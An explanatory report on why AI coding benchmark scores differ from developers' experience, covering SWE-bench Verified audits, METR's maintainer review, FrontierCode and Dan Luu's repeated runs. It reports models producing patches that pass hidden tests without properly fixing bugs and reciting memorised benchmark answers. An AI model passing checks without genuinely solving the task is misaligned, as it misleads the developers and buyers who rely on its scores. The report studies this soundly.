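# Why AI coding benchmark scores differ from developers' experience, and how much depends on the person using the tool

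## How coding agents are scored and what the person using them adds

Coding agents are AI systems that do programming work on request. They read and change the files of a software project, run the program, and try again when something breaks. Companies and researchers rank these agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks that a computer can grade. As of late 2026, the strongest agents solve most of the tasks in many benchmarks, including some that looked hard a year and a half earlier.

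Developers who use the same agents at work report much more mixed results. Some say they save more than a day a week, some say they spend the saved time on repairs, and users of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 models have contradicted one another about which is better. These differences can arise even when everyone reports accurately, because a score and a user's account come from different procedures. Following one small repair through both helps explain the difference.

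### A bug report becomes a merged change

Suppose a customer of a New York web shop complains that she ordered at 11:30 p.m. on 31 March but her invoice is dated 1 April. A developer at the shop pastes the complaint into a coding agent and asks for a fix.

The *model* is the AI system that has learned to program, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. It takes in text and puts out text, but it cannot open a file by itself. For that it needs a *harness*, the software that supplies its standing instructions, tools, memory and stopping rules. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot are the most popular harnesses, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), a summary of the programming question-and-answer site's annual survey.

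The two work in a loop. The harness sends the model the complaint and a list of available tools. The model returns a request, such as a search of the project for the word "invoice". The harness runs the search, adds the result to the text and sends everything back. A *coding agent* is a model running in such a loop. In the shop's case, the agent finds the line that prints the date and finds that the server records times in UTC, the world standard time, which is four hours ahead of New York in late March. The server therefore recorded half past eleven at night as half past three the next morning. The agent adds a conversion, runs the program on the customer's order, gets 31 March and stops.

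How well this goes also depends on the effort level and the context window. The *effort level* is a setting for how much reasoning the model does before and between actions. At low effort the agent may repair only the first faulty line it finds, while at high effort it is more likely to look for the same fault elsewhere, such as in the confirmation email. The *context window* is the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time. Instructions, files and error messages all take up that space, so in a long session the harness has to drop or condense older material, which can include a remark the developer made an hour ago.

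The agent then submits its work as a *pull request*, a proposed change to the project. A *maintainer*, someone with authority to accept or reject changes, reviews it and either merges it or sends it back.

### The same bug as a benchmark task

To turn this repair into a test, benchmark makers find a bug that people have already fixed and freeze a copy of the project as it stood just before the fix. They use the original bug report as the task text and keep the agent from seeing the tests that came with the human fix.

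The agent gets the report and the frozen copy of the code and works alone, with nobody to answer questions if the report is vague. When it stops, a script applies its change and runs the hidden tests. These usually include tests that failed before the human fix and should now pass, as well as tests that already passed and must keep passing, which check that the repair hasn't broken something else. The task scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, however close the agent came. The *pass rate* is the fraction of tasks that score 1. SWE-bench and its best-known subset, SWE-bench Verified, both work this way. Their tasks come from GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code.

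There are good reasons for each of these choices. Identical text gives every model the same chance, and keeping people out prevents anyone from giving a model the answer. Automatic tests cost little and give consistent results, which matters when a comparison needs thousands of attempts.

Hidden tests can also misjudge a fix, as the invoice bug shows. The agent could convert the date to the shop's time zone or to the customer's. Either resolves the complaint, because the shop and this customer are both on New York time. The two fixes give different dates for a customer in Los Angeles who orders at 10:30 p.m., when it is already the next day in New York. If the human fix used the shop's time zone and a hidden test checks the Los Angeles case, an agent that chose the customer's time zone fails, even though the bug report didn't rule that choice out. Tests can also pass a fix that a maintainer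 would probably send back, such as one that adds a clumsy date conversion when the project already has a good one.

An average score over tasks also hides *run-to-run variation*, the differences between results when the same model, harness and settings repeat the same task. Suppose two agents both score 80%. One solves the same four-fifths of the tasks on every attempt and never solves the rest, while the other has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt. A single run of the benchmark can't distinguish them, but a person working with both would notice the difference within days.

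Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026), an essay by Waldek Mastykarz, who promotes and tests coding agents there, lists what a SWE-bench task leaves out: a company's private code, its conventions, the written instructions a team keeps for its agents, and the many add-ons that compete for the model's attention. He also notes that most benchmark harnesses just supply the project and the issue and collect a patch. He wrongly includes in his list the cycle of running code, reading the errors and correcting them, which agents do go through when they take these tests. He also overreaches when he writes that a score holds no information about a use the benchmark did not test. He advises using scores to weed out weak models and to spot a new version that has got worse, and neither would work if that were true.

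### The same bug with somebody in charge

The shop's developer is the *operator*, the person who sets the task, supplies information, corrects the agent and judges the result. She influences the outcome before the agent starts, because she decides whether to give it the job. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 67% of those who develop with AI used it to generate code in areas they knew well and 61% used it for debugging, but only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. So a developer who says that the agent nearly always succeeds is describing jobs she picked because she expected it to succeed. Someone who uses the same model only for problems nobody else could solve will report a lower success rate.

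Next she writes the *specification*, where she tells the agent what result she wants, what constraints apply and how to tell when the work is done. She might write three lines: "Use the shop's time, because the accountant files tax by it. Do not change invoices already sent. The job is finished when the invoice and the confirmation email show the same date." None of this was in the customer's complaint, and an agent could not have worked out the second line from the code. Respondents to the survey seem to know how much this matters, since 85% chose project goals and requirements as a source of trusted context for AI, ahead of code and documentation at 73%.

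She can put instructions that apply to every job in an *instruction file*, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads when it starts work. To study what people write in these files, Dong, Sampath and colleagues at Google (2025), in *From Correctness to Collaboration*, collected 91 of them from one large technology company, each from a different project. They sorted 15 by hand to build a list of categories, then had a language model label the rest. In a check on five files, 94.4% of the model's labels were correct, and it applied 91.2% of the labels it should have.

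The resulting list has 15 wanted behaviours under four headings, and passing tests is a small part of it. Engineers told their agents to follow the project's own procedures, reuse existing helper code, run the build before saying the work was done, leave unrelated code alone, present a plan for approval, and ask when stuck. Asking has no value in a benchmark where nobody replies. The files come from a single company, and they record what engineers asked for, which may not be what the agents did. They are still decent evidence that hidden tests measure only part of what working developers consider good work.

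*Guardrails* are automatic checks or limits on the agent's work. The shop's developer could require the agent to reproduce the wrong date in a failing test before it changes anything, to guard against it confidently fixing some other problem. She could also forbid changes to the database. Such limits are common. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a smaller survey of 1,100 people, conducted in late April, in which 60% of respondents said they block agents from making system changes without approval, and 63% said they rarely or never let an agent run entirely on autopilot. The share using agents at work had risen to 59%, from 31% in 2025. Most people who use an agent therefore set limits that a standard benchmark does not include.

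The operator can also interrupt the agent. If she sees it about to use the customer's time zone by mistake, she can correct it in one sentence, whereas the benchmark would let it continue and score the result zero. She also decides which result to keep, which can raise the success rate considerably. Suppose an agent gets a task right 60% of the time and the operator can recognise a good result. With up to three fresh attempts, the chance that at least one is good is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. The true figure is lower because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the attempts are not independent. If she cannot tell a good repair from a plausible one, she keeps the first attempt that looks fine, and the success rate returns to 60%, or falls below it on tasks where bad answers look especially good.

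*Assisted performance* is what a person and an agent achieve together. It can be far better than what either achieves alone, but it can also be worse than what the person achieves alone if checking and fixing the agent's code takes longer than writing the code would have.

### What a result depends on

Any report of how well an agent did, whether a leaderboard entry or a complaint over lunch, is the joint product of seven things plus luck:

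| Source of difference | In a typical benchmark | In a developer's own work |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The thing under comparison | Whatever the employer pays for this month |
| Harness and settings | Often bare, the same for every task | A commercial product with add-ons, at an effort level the user may never have looked at |
| Specification | Fixed text, often an old bug report | Anything from one line to several pages, open to revision |
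| Guardrails | The tests already in the frozen project | Tests, type checks, permissions, required steps, or nothing |
| Operator | Nobody | A person with some amount of skill, patience and knowledge of the project |
| Task | Public bugs that somebody has already fixed | Whatever the user chooses to hand over |
| Grading rule | Hidden tests, pass or fail | The judgment of a user or maintainer, sometimes weeks later |
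| Chance | Spread over many tasks, sometimes over repeated runs | Often a single attempt that stuck in the memory |

Benchmark makers try to keep every row of the table constant except the first, the model, so that any difference in scores comes from the model. They manage this imperfectly, since companies that publish scores for their own models often choose the harness and the effort level too. In users' reports, all the rows can vary at once. When two developers disagree about a model, the cause may be a difference in any row, and usually neither has written down enough to tell which.

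The rows also don't simply add up. Mastykarz suggests that a model which leads in a bare harness could fall behind in one full of tools and long instructions, because it copes badly with the clutter. If he is right, which model is best depends on the harness. He argues this without measuring it, and the scores of 92% and 88% in his example are illustrations, so experiments are needed to show how large such reversals are in practice.

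### What developers say about trust and "almost right" code

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026*, the newest large survey, received 30,903 responses from 169 countries, and about 14,300 people answered its question on trust. The biggest group, 48.0%, trust AI output when they can easily verify it. Another 16.3% trust it for many tasks but not for important work decisions, and an equal share trust it only for low-risk work. A further 12.3% do not trust it for most work tasks, and 6.6% trust it for many tasks, including important decisions. For almost half of these people, trust depends less on the model than on how easy the output is to check, which varies with the task, the available tests and their own knowledge.

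Stack Overflow adds four of these groups together to get 87% with some level of trust. It calls this a huge increase from 31% the year before, but the two figures aren't comparable because the question changed. In 2025 people rated their trust in the accuracy of AI output on a scale from high trust to high distrust, while in 2026 they chose among conditions for trusting it. Someone who somewhat distrusted the output and therefore read every line in both years could have counted as a sceptic in 2025 and as one of the trusting 87% in 2026.

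In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025*, 66% of respondents said they had run into AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45.2% said that debugging AI-generated code took more time. More people distrusted the accuracy of the output (46%) than trusted it (33%). Yet 69% of those who rated the effects of agents on their work agreed that agents had made them more productive, so the people who reported problems and the people who reported higher productivity must largely be the same.

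Benchmarks and users also differ most in how they judge near misses. An invoice fix that uses the wrong time zone scores zero, the same as a fix that crashes the shop. For the operator, the crash does less harm because she sees it at once. If she spots the wrong time zone, the job is nine-tenths done, but if she misses it, she ends up in a dispute with the tax office later.

Other surveys give mixed results. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI* (2026) covers research by Atlassian, a maker of project management software. The share of developers saving ten or more hours a week with AI fell from 68% to 26% in a year, and only 28% noticed less friction than before AI. Over roughly the same year, favourable views of AI tools among Stack Overflow's respondents rose from 60% to 62%. Developers may like a tool even when it saves them less time than it used to, or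 they may have lost track of how long the work took without it. We can't tell which from these figures. Sonar, which sells code-checking software and so has an interest in the answer, surveyed more than 1,100 professional developers for 2026. It found that 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48% always verified it before committing it to a project, and 38% found it more work to review than a colleague's code.

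All of these are self-reports, and Our World in Data cautions that Stack Overflow's respondents are not a random sample, since frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey. The larger problem is that each headline percentage pools people with different models, harnesses, projects and habits of checking. These surveys can show that experiences differ widely, but finding out why requires changing one factor while keeping most of the others fixed.

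## SWE-bench Verified: passing the tests and being fit to merge

The grading rule is the easiest factor to isolate, because two graders can judge the same piece of work. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which maintainers of open-source projects reviewed AI-written fixes, nearly all of which had passed the hidden tests of SWE-bench Verified. After METR adjusted for the reviewers' inconsistency, it found that maintainers would not have merged about half of the passing fixes. A few weeks earlier OpenAI, which had released the benchmark, had stopped using it, partly because the tests kept rejecting correct fixes. The tests look too lenient in METR's results and too harsh in OpenAI's, but both findings hold up and are compatible because the two organisations looked at different tasks and fixes.

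### How OpenAI chose the 500 tasks

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The tests that came with the human fixes often matched the bug reports poorly. In one task, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user complained that a function ignored a setting called "copy". After some discussion, the developers decided to warn people that the setting was obsolete, and the hidden test checks for the exact wording of that warning. An agent sees the complaint but not the discussion, so it has almost no chance of passing.

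OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company tried to remove such tasks. It had 93 developers rate 1,699 randomly drawn tasks, with three developers rating each task separately. They scored each task from 0 to 3 on how vague its description was and on how likely its tests were to fail a valid solution. If any of the three gave a 2 or a 3 on either scale, OpenAI discarded the task. This deliberately strict rule removed 68.3% of the tasks. The raters flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, with many flagged for both. From the roughly 540 tasks left, OpenAI kept as many of the longest ones as it could and filled the rest of the 500 places at random.

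Most tasks are small. The raters guessed that 196 of the 500 would take a developer less than 15 minutes, and that only 45 would take more than an hour. In the part of the benchmark that METR later studied, the human fixes changed about 17 lines of code on average. A high score is therefore mostly evidence about short fixes, and a developer who gives an agent a week of work shouldn't expect the same success rate.

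GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, solved 33.2% of the screened set with the best harness that OpenAI tried, compared with 16% of the original set. An easier mix of tasks could explain part of that increase. But scores also rose within each band of difficulty, as you would expect if many of the discarded tasks had been impossible rather than just hard.

The benchmark probably caught on because the bugs were real, people had checked the tasks, the best models still failed most of them, and new software made the tests run more reliably. Model developers soon routinely included the score in their launch announcements. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, an essay accepted by the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, Ganhotra (2026) describes how the scores spread from those announcements to sales decks and executive briefings. He cites a survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs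 in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model.

### Why OpenAI gave it up

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from problems with the models or with the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI ran its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks (27.6%) that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and another team checked any problem they reported.

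They found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49 of them, the tests required a detail of the human solution that the task description didn't mention. For example, one task is to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, produce diagrams that take account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it expects. The hidden tests load a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name, so an agent that solves the problem correctly and calls its function something else scores zero. OpenAI first called such tests "narrow" and later "overly strict".

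In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one human fix to SymPy, a mathematics library, dealt with three bugs. The benchmark's task describes only one of them but tests for all three, so agents often fixed the described bug and failed the tests for the other two. The last seven tasks had various other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with. Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, which is a minimum because the audit left out the other 362 tasks. Even this minimum is well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated earlier. Epoch had relied in part on three people having screened every task, but the screeners evidently missed a good deal. People reading a test can easily overlook a function name it requires, but they can spot it much more easily once a strong model has failed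 the task dozens of times.

If no model could fairly pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest legitimate score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The leading model had already scored 80.9%, so a better model could legitimately gain at most 2.7 points.

Models were also passing tasks that they shouldn't have been able to pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. These are worth 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months. One task, from the website-building toolkit Django, has tests that require a new setting named `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning includes the setting and roughly which version of Django introduced it. The model had apparently learned this from release notes in its training data.

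This is usually called *contamination*, meaning that the training data included a benchmark's tasks or their answers. OpenAI had warned of it in 2024, since the tasks come from public websites and companies train models on much of the public web. To look for it more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task, with up to 15 turns to draw out whatever they had retained. GPT-5 could see the human fix, so a separate check excluded cases where it revealed too much. All three models reproduced material from some tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote the exact fix after a hint of a few words, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment verbatim, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of the task and its solution from only the task's ID number.

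This proves that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much that raised their scores, and OpenAI gives no estimate. In a 2024 paper cited by Ganhotra, Riddell, Ni and Cohan compared models' results on the problems most and least similar to their training data, and found gaps of 32% to 62.5% on two older benchmarks. These gaps probably overstate the effect of memory, because problems that appear often on the web may also be easier.

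OpenAI had a possible motive for dropping the benchmark, because Anthropic's models had led it for most of its history, a fact METR mentions in another context. But the pylint and SymPy tests are public, so anyone can check the examples, and one of the models OpenAI caught reciting answers was its own.

### The replacement had the same trouble

OpenAI advised other developers to move to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks and, it thought, less contamination. About five months later it withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which Ganhotra dates to July 2026, covers the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro rather than SWE-bench Verified. The best pass rate on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

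This time OpenAI started with every task and looked for faults that made passing either too easy or too hard. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents reviewed these, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers looked at each flagged task separately and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%.

Most of the faults were familiar, such as over-strict tests and requirements missing from the description. Other tasks had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

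These figures are hard to reconcile with a pass rate of 80.3%. Subtracting the 9.4% of tasks where passing was too easy from the engineers' 34.1% leaves about a quarter of tasks with faults that should mostly have stopped a good solution. A model without inside knowledge should therefore have passed at most about 75%, or about 77% by the agents' lower counts. Either the reviewers marked some tasks as faulty that a careful programmer could pass, or the models guessed well or remembered some of the answers. OpenAI had also found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, though less than in SWE-bench Verified.

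### What maintainers would have merged

METR recruited four active maintainers to judge whether fixes that passed were any good, which none of these audits did. Two were from scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. Their three projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The fixes came from five models: the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Epoch AI had already run all five on the benchmark, so METR could use the same patches that produced their scores.

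The maintainers reviewed 296 AI pull requests, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. They worked on GitHub, as usual, and did not know whether a person or a model had written the code. METR made some allowances for the models by deleting stray debugging files and telling the reviewers not to mind if a patch came without tests of its own, which maintainers normally expect.

Reviewers are inconsistent, and a strict one might reject nearly anything, so METR mixed in 47 human fixes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68%. A model whose patches were as good as those fixes would also get about 68%, so METR counts 68% as a score of 100% and divides every acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. The benchmark score needs no adjustment because all the human fixes pass the tests.

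On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. For a model that passes the tests on 60% of tasks and gets 34% accepted, the adjustment narrows the gap from 26 points to 10.

Treating the rejected human fixes as noise seems mostly fair. The reviewers rated about 85% of the human fixes as at least four-fifths of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections must have been over minor problems. However, a maintainer may have recognised an old fix from their own project and approved it without much scrutiny. That would have raised the 68% acceptance rate for human fixes and made the models look worse by comparison.

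The human fixes also had the advantage of being final versions, which had generally been through comments and revisions before being merged, while the models got one attempt and no feedback. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of mergeable work, and it thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The study measures how often a first draft is good enough, which is also what a benchmark score appears to measure.

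Many of the rejected patches needed more than minor fixes. Even when METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the models' adjusted scores were only about half of their benchmark scores.

Maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, or failure to fix the bug. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also produced more patches that passed without properly solving the problem. With Claude 4 Opus, the share of mergeable patches barely changed, but the model wrote working code of poor quality for many tasks on which the earlier model had failed the tests. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved on code quality, where GPT-5 was clearly behind the Claude models. A person using these tools would notice the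 differences, because poorly written code that works is a smaller problem than a bug that only appears to be fixed.

METR also looked at whether the gap was growing. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but with a standard error of 5.5, this could easily be chance. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn alone, acceptance rose faster than benchmark scores. There is good evidence that the gap exists, but very little on whether it is growing or shrinking.

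The newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, is more than a year old, so today's agents may not do as badly. The gap may not have closed, though. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six current models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, although the tasks were general office work and not code review. In an earlier METR trial, experienced developers took longer when they used AI, and METR says the gap makes that slowdown a little less surprising.

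### How tests can be too harsh and too lenient

OpenAI's first audit started from tasks that a strong model kept failing, so it would find tests that were too strict but hardly any that were too lenient, since a lenient test produces passes. METR mostly reviewed patches that had passed, so it could find lenient grading but had little chance of finding overly strict grading. A benchmark can easily have both problems, on different tasks.

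The two studies overlap slightly in the 31 failed patches that METR's maintainers reviewed. Those patches covered 27 tasks, only one of which (3.7%) had a fix that the tests rejected but a maintainer would have merged. That seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 59.4%.

Most of the difference comes from how each group selected its sample. OpenAI's 138 tasks were the ones on which o3 was unreliable, and such a group contains a high share of faulty tasks because even an excellent model fails them. METR's failed patches came from a range of models, some of them much weaker, which also got many fair tasks wrong. OpenAI's engineers also asked whether a test *could* fail a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged a particular patch, which may have been bad even if it ran into an unfair test. With only one case in a sample of 27 tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anything up to about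 19%. All of OpenAI's published examples also come from projects that METR did not cover.

A rough calculation suggests that lenient tests distort the score more than harsh ones do. If a model passes 80 out of 100 tasks, maintainers would merge about 40 of those 80 fixes at METR's rate. If 59.4% of the 20 failures are due to faulty tests, as among OpenAI's hard tasks, and the model's fix was correct in every such case, that gives 12 more working fixes. Maintainers would merge perhaps 6 of them, for a total of 46. Lenient tests therefore raise this model's score by 40 points, while harsh tests lower it by 6. The merge rate comes from older models, so 46 is not a forecast for a current one, but the effect of lenient tests would have to shrink a great deal before the two errors cancelled out.

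Harsh tests and contamination matter most when comparing the top models, because they affect the last few tasks on which those models differ. Lenient grading matters to anyone deciding how much review time to budget. Better tests would only partly fix this, because they can catch remaining bugs, but tests of what a program does can't detect messy code.

### Grading for the merge

FrontierCode is the most direct attempt so far to make maintainers' judgment part of the grading. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, made it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, released in June. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and listed the criteria a good solution to each should meet.

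Some criteria are *blockers*, meaning that the maintainer would refuse to merge a change that failed them. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. One that clears them all gets a weighted share of the points on the full list, which also covers matters such as style and readability. The checks go well beyond running hidden tests:

- If the agent has written its own tests, they must fail on the original, broken code. A test that passes there hasn't detected the bug.
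- The change must stay within set limits on which files it touches and how much it alters.
- Where a correct solution uses different names from the reference solution, a language model adapts the tests to fit. This would have rescued many good answers to the pylint task.
- A language model also reviews the code for quality, following the maintainer's written instructions.

In one task, the agent has to write a helper function that prints warnings and use it for every warning in the program. When a warning ran to several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the helper for the first line and printed the rest the old way. The output is identical, so an ordinary output test would pass. But if someone later changes the helper to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning will go there. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the solution scores zero.

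That is a reasonable objection from a maintainer, but an operator could settle it with one sentence to the agent. FrontierCode corrects SWE-bench Verified's standard for judging code but still allows only one attempt, so the agent never receives that feedback.

The second version came out on 27 October. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), it draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blockers. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines than those of version 1.1. It also puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness. If the request mentions a bug that also exists in neighbouring code, a good agent should find and fix it in both places.

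This is close to the fault that OpenAI found in the SymPy task, where the tests covered bugs that the description never mentioned. However, an agent is supposed to be able to work out FrontierCode's unstated requirements from the request and the surrounding code. Whether it can depends on how carefully each task was written. Cognition seems to have taken care over this, since task writers have to try to cheat their own grading with a bad solution, and then write a valid solution unlike the reference to see whether it passes.

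The table combines Cognition's launch results with two scores from Anthropic's 9 November comparison, as reported by Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% | – | – |
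| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The eight models tested on both versions scored within 11 points of each other on version 1.1, but their scores spanned 28 points on version 2.0. SWE-2 dropped from third place among them to sixth. Version 2.0 introduced both harder tasks and stricter criteria, so we can't tell from the table which had the larger effect. A buyer who saw only the version 1.1 scores would have thought these models much more alike than they are on demanding work.

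Maintainers would probably merge more than 49.1% of Claude Fable 5.2's changes. That figure is an average score, and a solution that clears every blocker can still lose points for style, so the average can never exceed the share of solutions that clear the blockers and will usually be below it. The score also isn't comparable with METR's adjusted figures. METR's maintainers rejected 32% of human fixes, and FrontierCode's scores include no correction for how often a competent person would fall short of the same criteria. Fable and Gemini 4 Carbon also ran at different effort levels, "Xhigh" and "Medium" respectively.

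Lu and colleagues say that FrontierCode misjudges solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro, although they apply that number to wrongly accepted solutions in one place and to all errors in another. Cognition was measuring its own benchmark, but Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, includes FrontierCode 2.0 among the nine tests in its main index.

### An audit trail for leaderboards

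Ganhotra doesn't think another benchmark will solve the problem, because the next one can fail as the last two did. His rule is "no leaderboard without an audit trail". He says anyone who publishes a score should also report how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the benchmark's makers did about leaks into training data, and how uncertain the result is. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, the publisher should also report a separate score for those.

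He wants the same for companies' private benchmarks, which now appear beside the public ones in launch announcements. OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on a test called "Expert-SWE (Internal)", against 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It didn't say what the tasks were or who had checked them, so outsiders can't tell whether the 4.6-point gain means anything.

The proposal would work well for harsh tests, and it would take little work where an audit has already been done. In 2024 OpenAI released its raters' verdicts on every task they examined. Ganhotra points out that after its two audits in 2026, OpenAI published its conclusions but no verdicts on individual tasks. With a list of the 82 faulty tasks, anyone could recalculate old scores on the other 418 in an afternoon and see whether the models' ranking changed.

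An audit trail can show that somebody checked for memorised answers, but it can't rule out contamination, because a model that fails to recite a fix may still have learned from it. Labs already disclose some evidence of contamination, with little effect. Ganhotra quotes footnotes in which OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge signs of memorisation in their own coding scores, but both companies kept reporting those scores.

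The trail would help least with the gap that METR found. Even if every test in a benchmark were fair and every requirement public, half of the passing fixes could still be unfit to merge. Somebody has to show the fixes to maintainers to find out. METR needed four maintainers for 95 small tasks, and its result went out of date as new models appeared. A leaderboard could publish a maintainer review of a sample of each model's passing fixes, which would be a useful addition to Ganhotra's list.

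Openness also conflicts with keeping the tasks secret. When Cognition launched FrontierCode, it said it had no plans to publish the tasks, so that they would stay out of training data. A full public record of what each test requires would reveal part of the answers. Outside auditors could inspect the tasks under an agreement and publish only totals, but readers would then have to trust the auditors.

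## Dan Luu's repeated runs: why users disagree about which model is better

Even if the grader never makes a mistake, a score can mislead because of chance or the choice of tasks. The programmer Dan Luu describes running into both problems in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*. In 2026, he was checking his colleagues' recommendation of "caveman mode", an add-on that makes a coding agent reply in clipped, caveman-like English. AI companies charge by the *token*, a word or part of a word, so shorter replies cost less. 404 Media, a technology news site, found companies using the add-on to hold down their AI bills. Its creator says its users include developers at OpenAI, Nvidia and GitHub.

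The add-on's description promised 65% fewer tokens in one place and 75% in another, along with three times the speed. Luu looked for evidence and found mostly enthusiasm. So he had an agent build three small tests, and spent about 15 seconds typing the instructions for each:

- **Compression:** speed up a program that compresses files in the bzip2 format.
- **Decompression:** speed up the program that unpacks them.
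- **Game:** write a program that plays the game Lost Cities and takes at most ten milliseconds per move.

### One run, two runs, fifty runs

Luu started with the compression task and GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" effort level. A speed-up of 1.0 means that the agent's version runs exactly as fast as the original, and anything lower means that the agent made it slower. These are the averages after one, two and fifty runs with and without caveman mode:

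| Runs of each | Speed-up (caveman / normal) | Cost per run | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.027 / 0.987 | $12.10 / $23.10 | 9 / 14 minutes |
| 2 | 1.0 / 1.0 | $12.45 / $40.38 | 9 / 18 minutes |
| 50 | 1.03 / 1.01 | $17.97 / $24.21 | 14 / 17 minutes |

After one run, caveman mode produces faster code than normal mode and costs 48% less. After two, its code is no longer faster, but the saving has grown to 69%, close to the figure in the add-on's description. The saving grew because the second normal run was expensive. It must have cost about $58 to bring the normal average to $40.38. After fifty runs, the saving is 26%, so a developer who stopped after two would have reported a saving more than twice as large.

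The other two tasks changed the verdict again. Luu had GPT-5.5 write a script to estimate how likely it was that caveman mode really was better on each measure:

| Task | Better result | Cheaper | Quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.958 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Decompression | 0.17 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Game | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

Caveman mode probably improves the result on compression and probably worsens it on the other two. Luu points out in a later essay that compression and decompression are about as closely related as two programming tasks can be. When he added GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini and ran every effort level, the pattern became even less clear. He decided the average difference was too small to bother with.

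The add-on's creator might not object, having written in the Hacker News discussion under tosh (2026), *A Claude Code skill that makes Claude talk like a caveman*, that the project was meant as a joke and that it shortens the visible reply, not the model's hidden reasoning. That would explain why the savings shrink on real work. For a short question, the reply is most of the cost, but in a long programming job most of the tokens go to reasoning and code.

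Luu also noticed that his results on these tasks matched both sides of an argument he had seen online. When GPT-5.5 came out, some users wrote that it wandered off and overthought problems, making GPT-5.4 better and cheaper. Others found GPT-5.5 cheaper because it made fewer mistakes that it then had to fix. On the compression task, GPT-5.4 got better results for much less money. On the game task, GPT-5.5 did much better, and at "high" effort it cost about the same as GPT-5.4 at "xhigh". Both groups of users could therefore have been describing their own work accurately.

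### How often the worse choice wins

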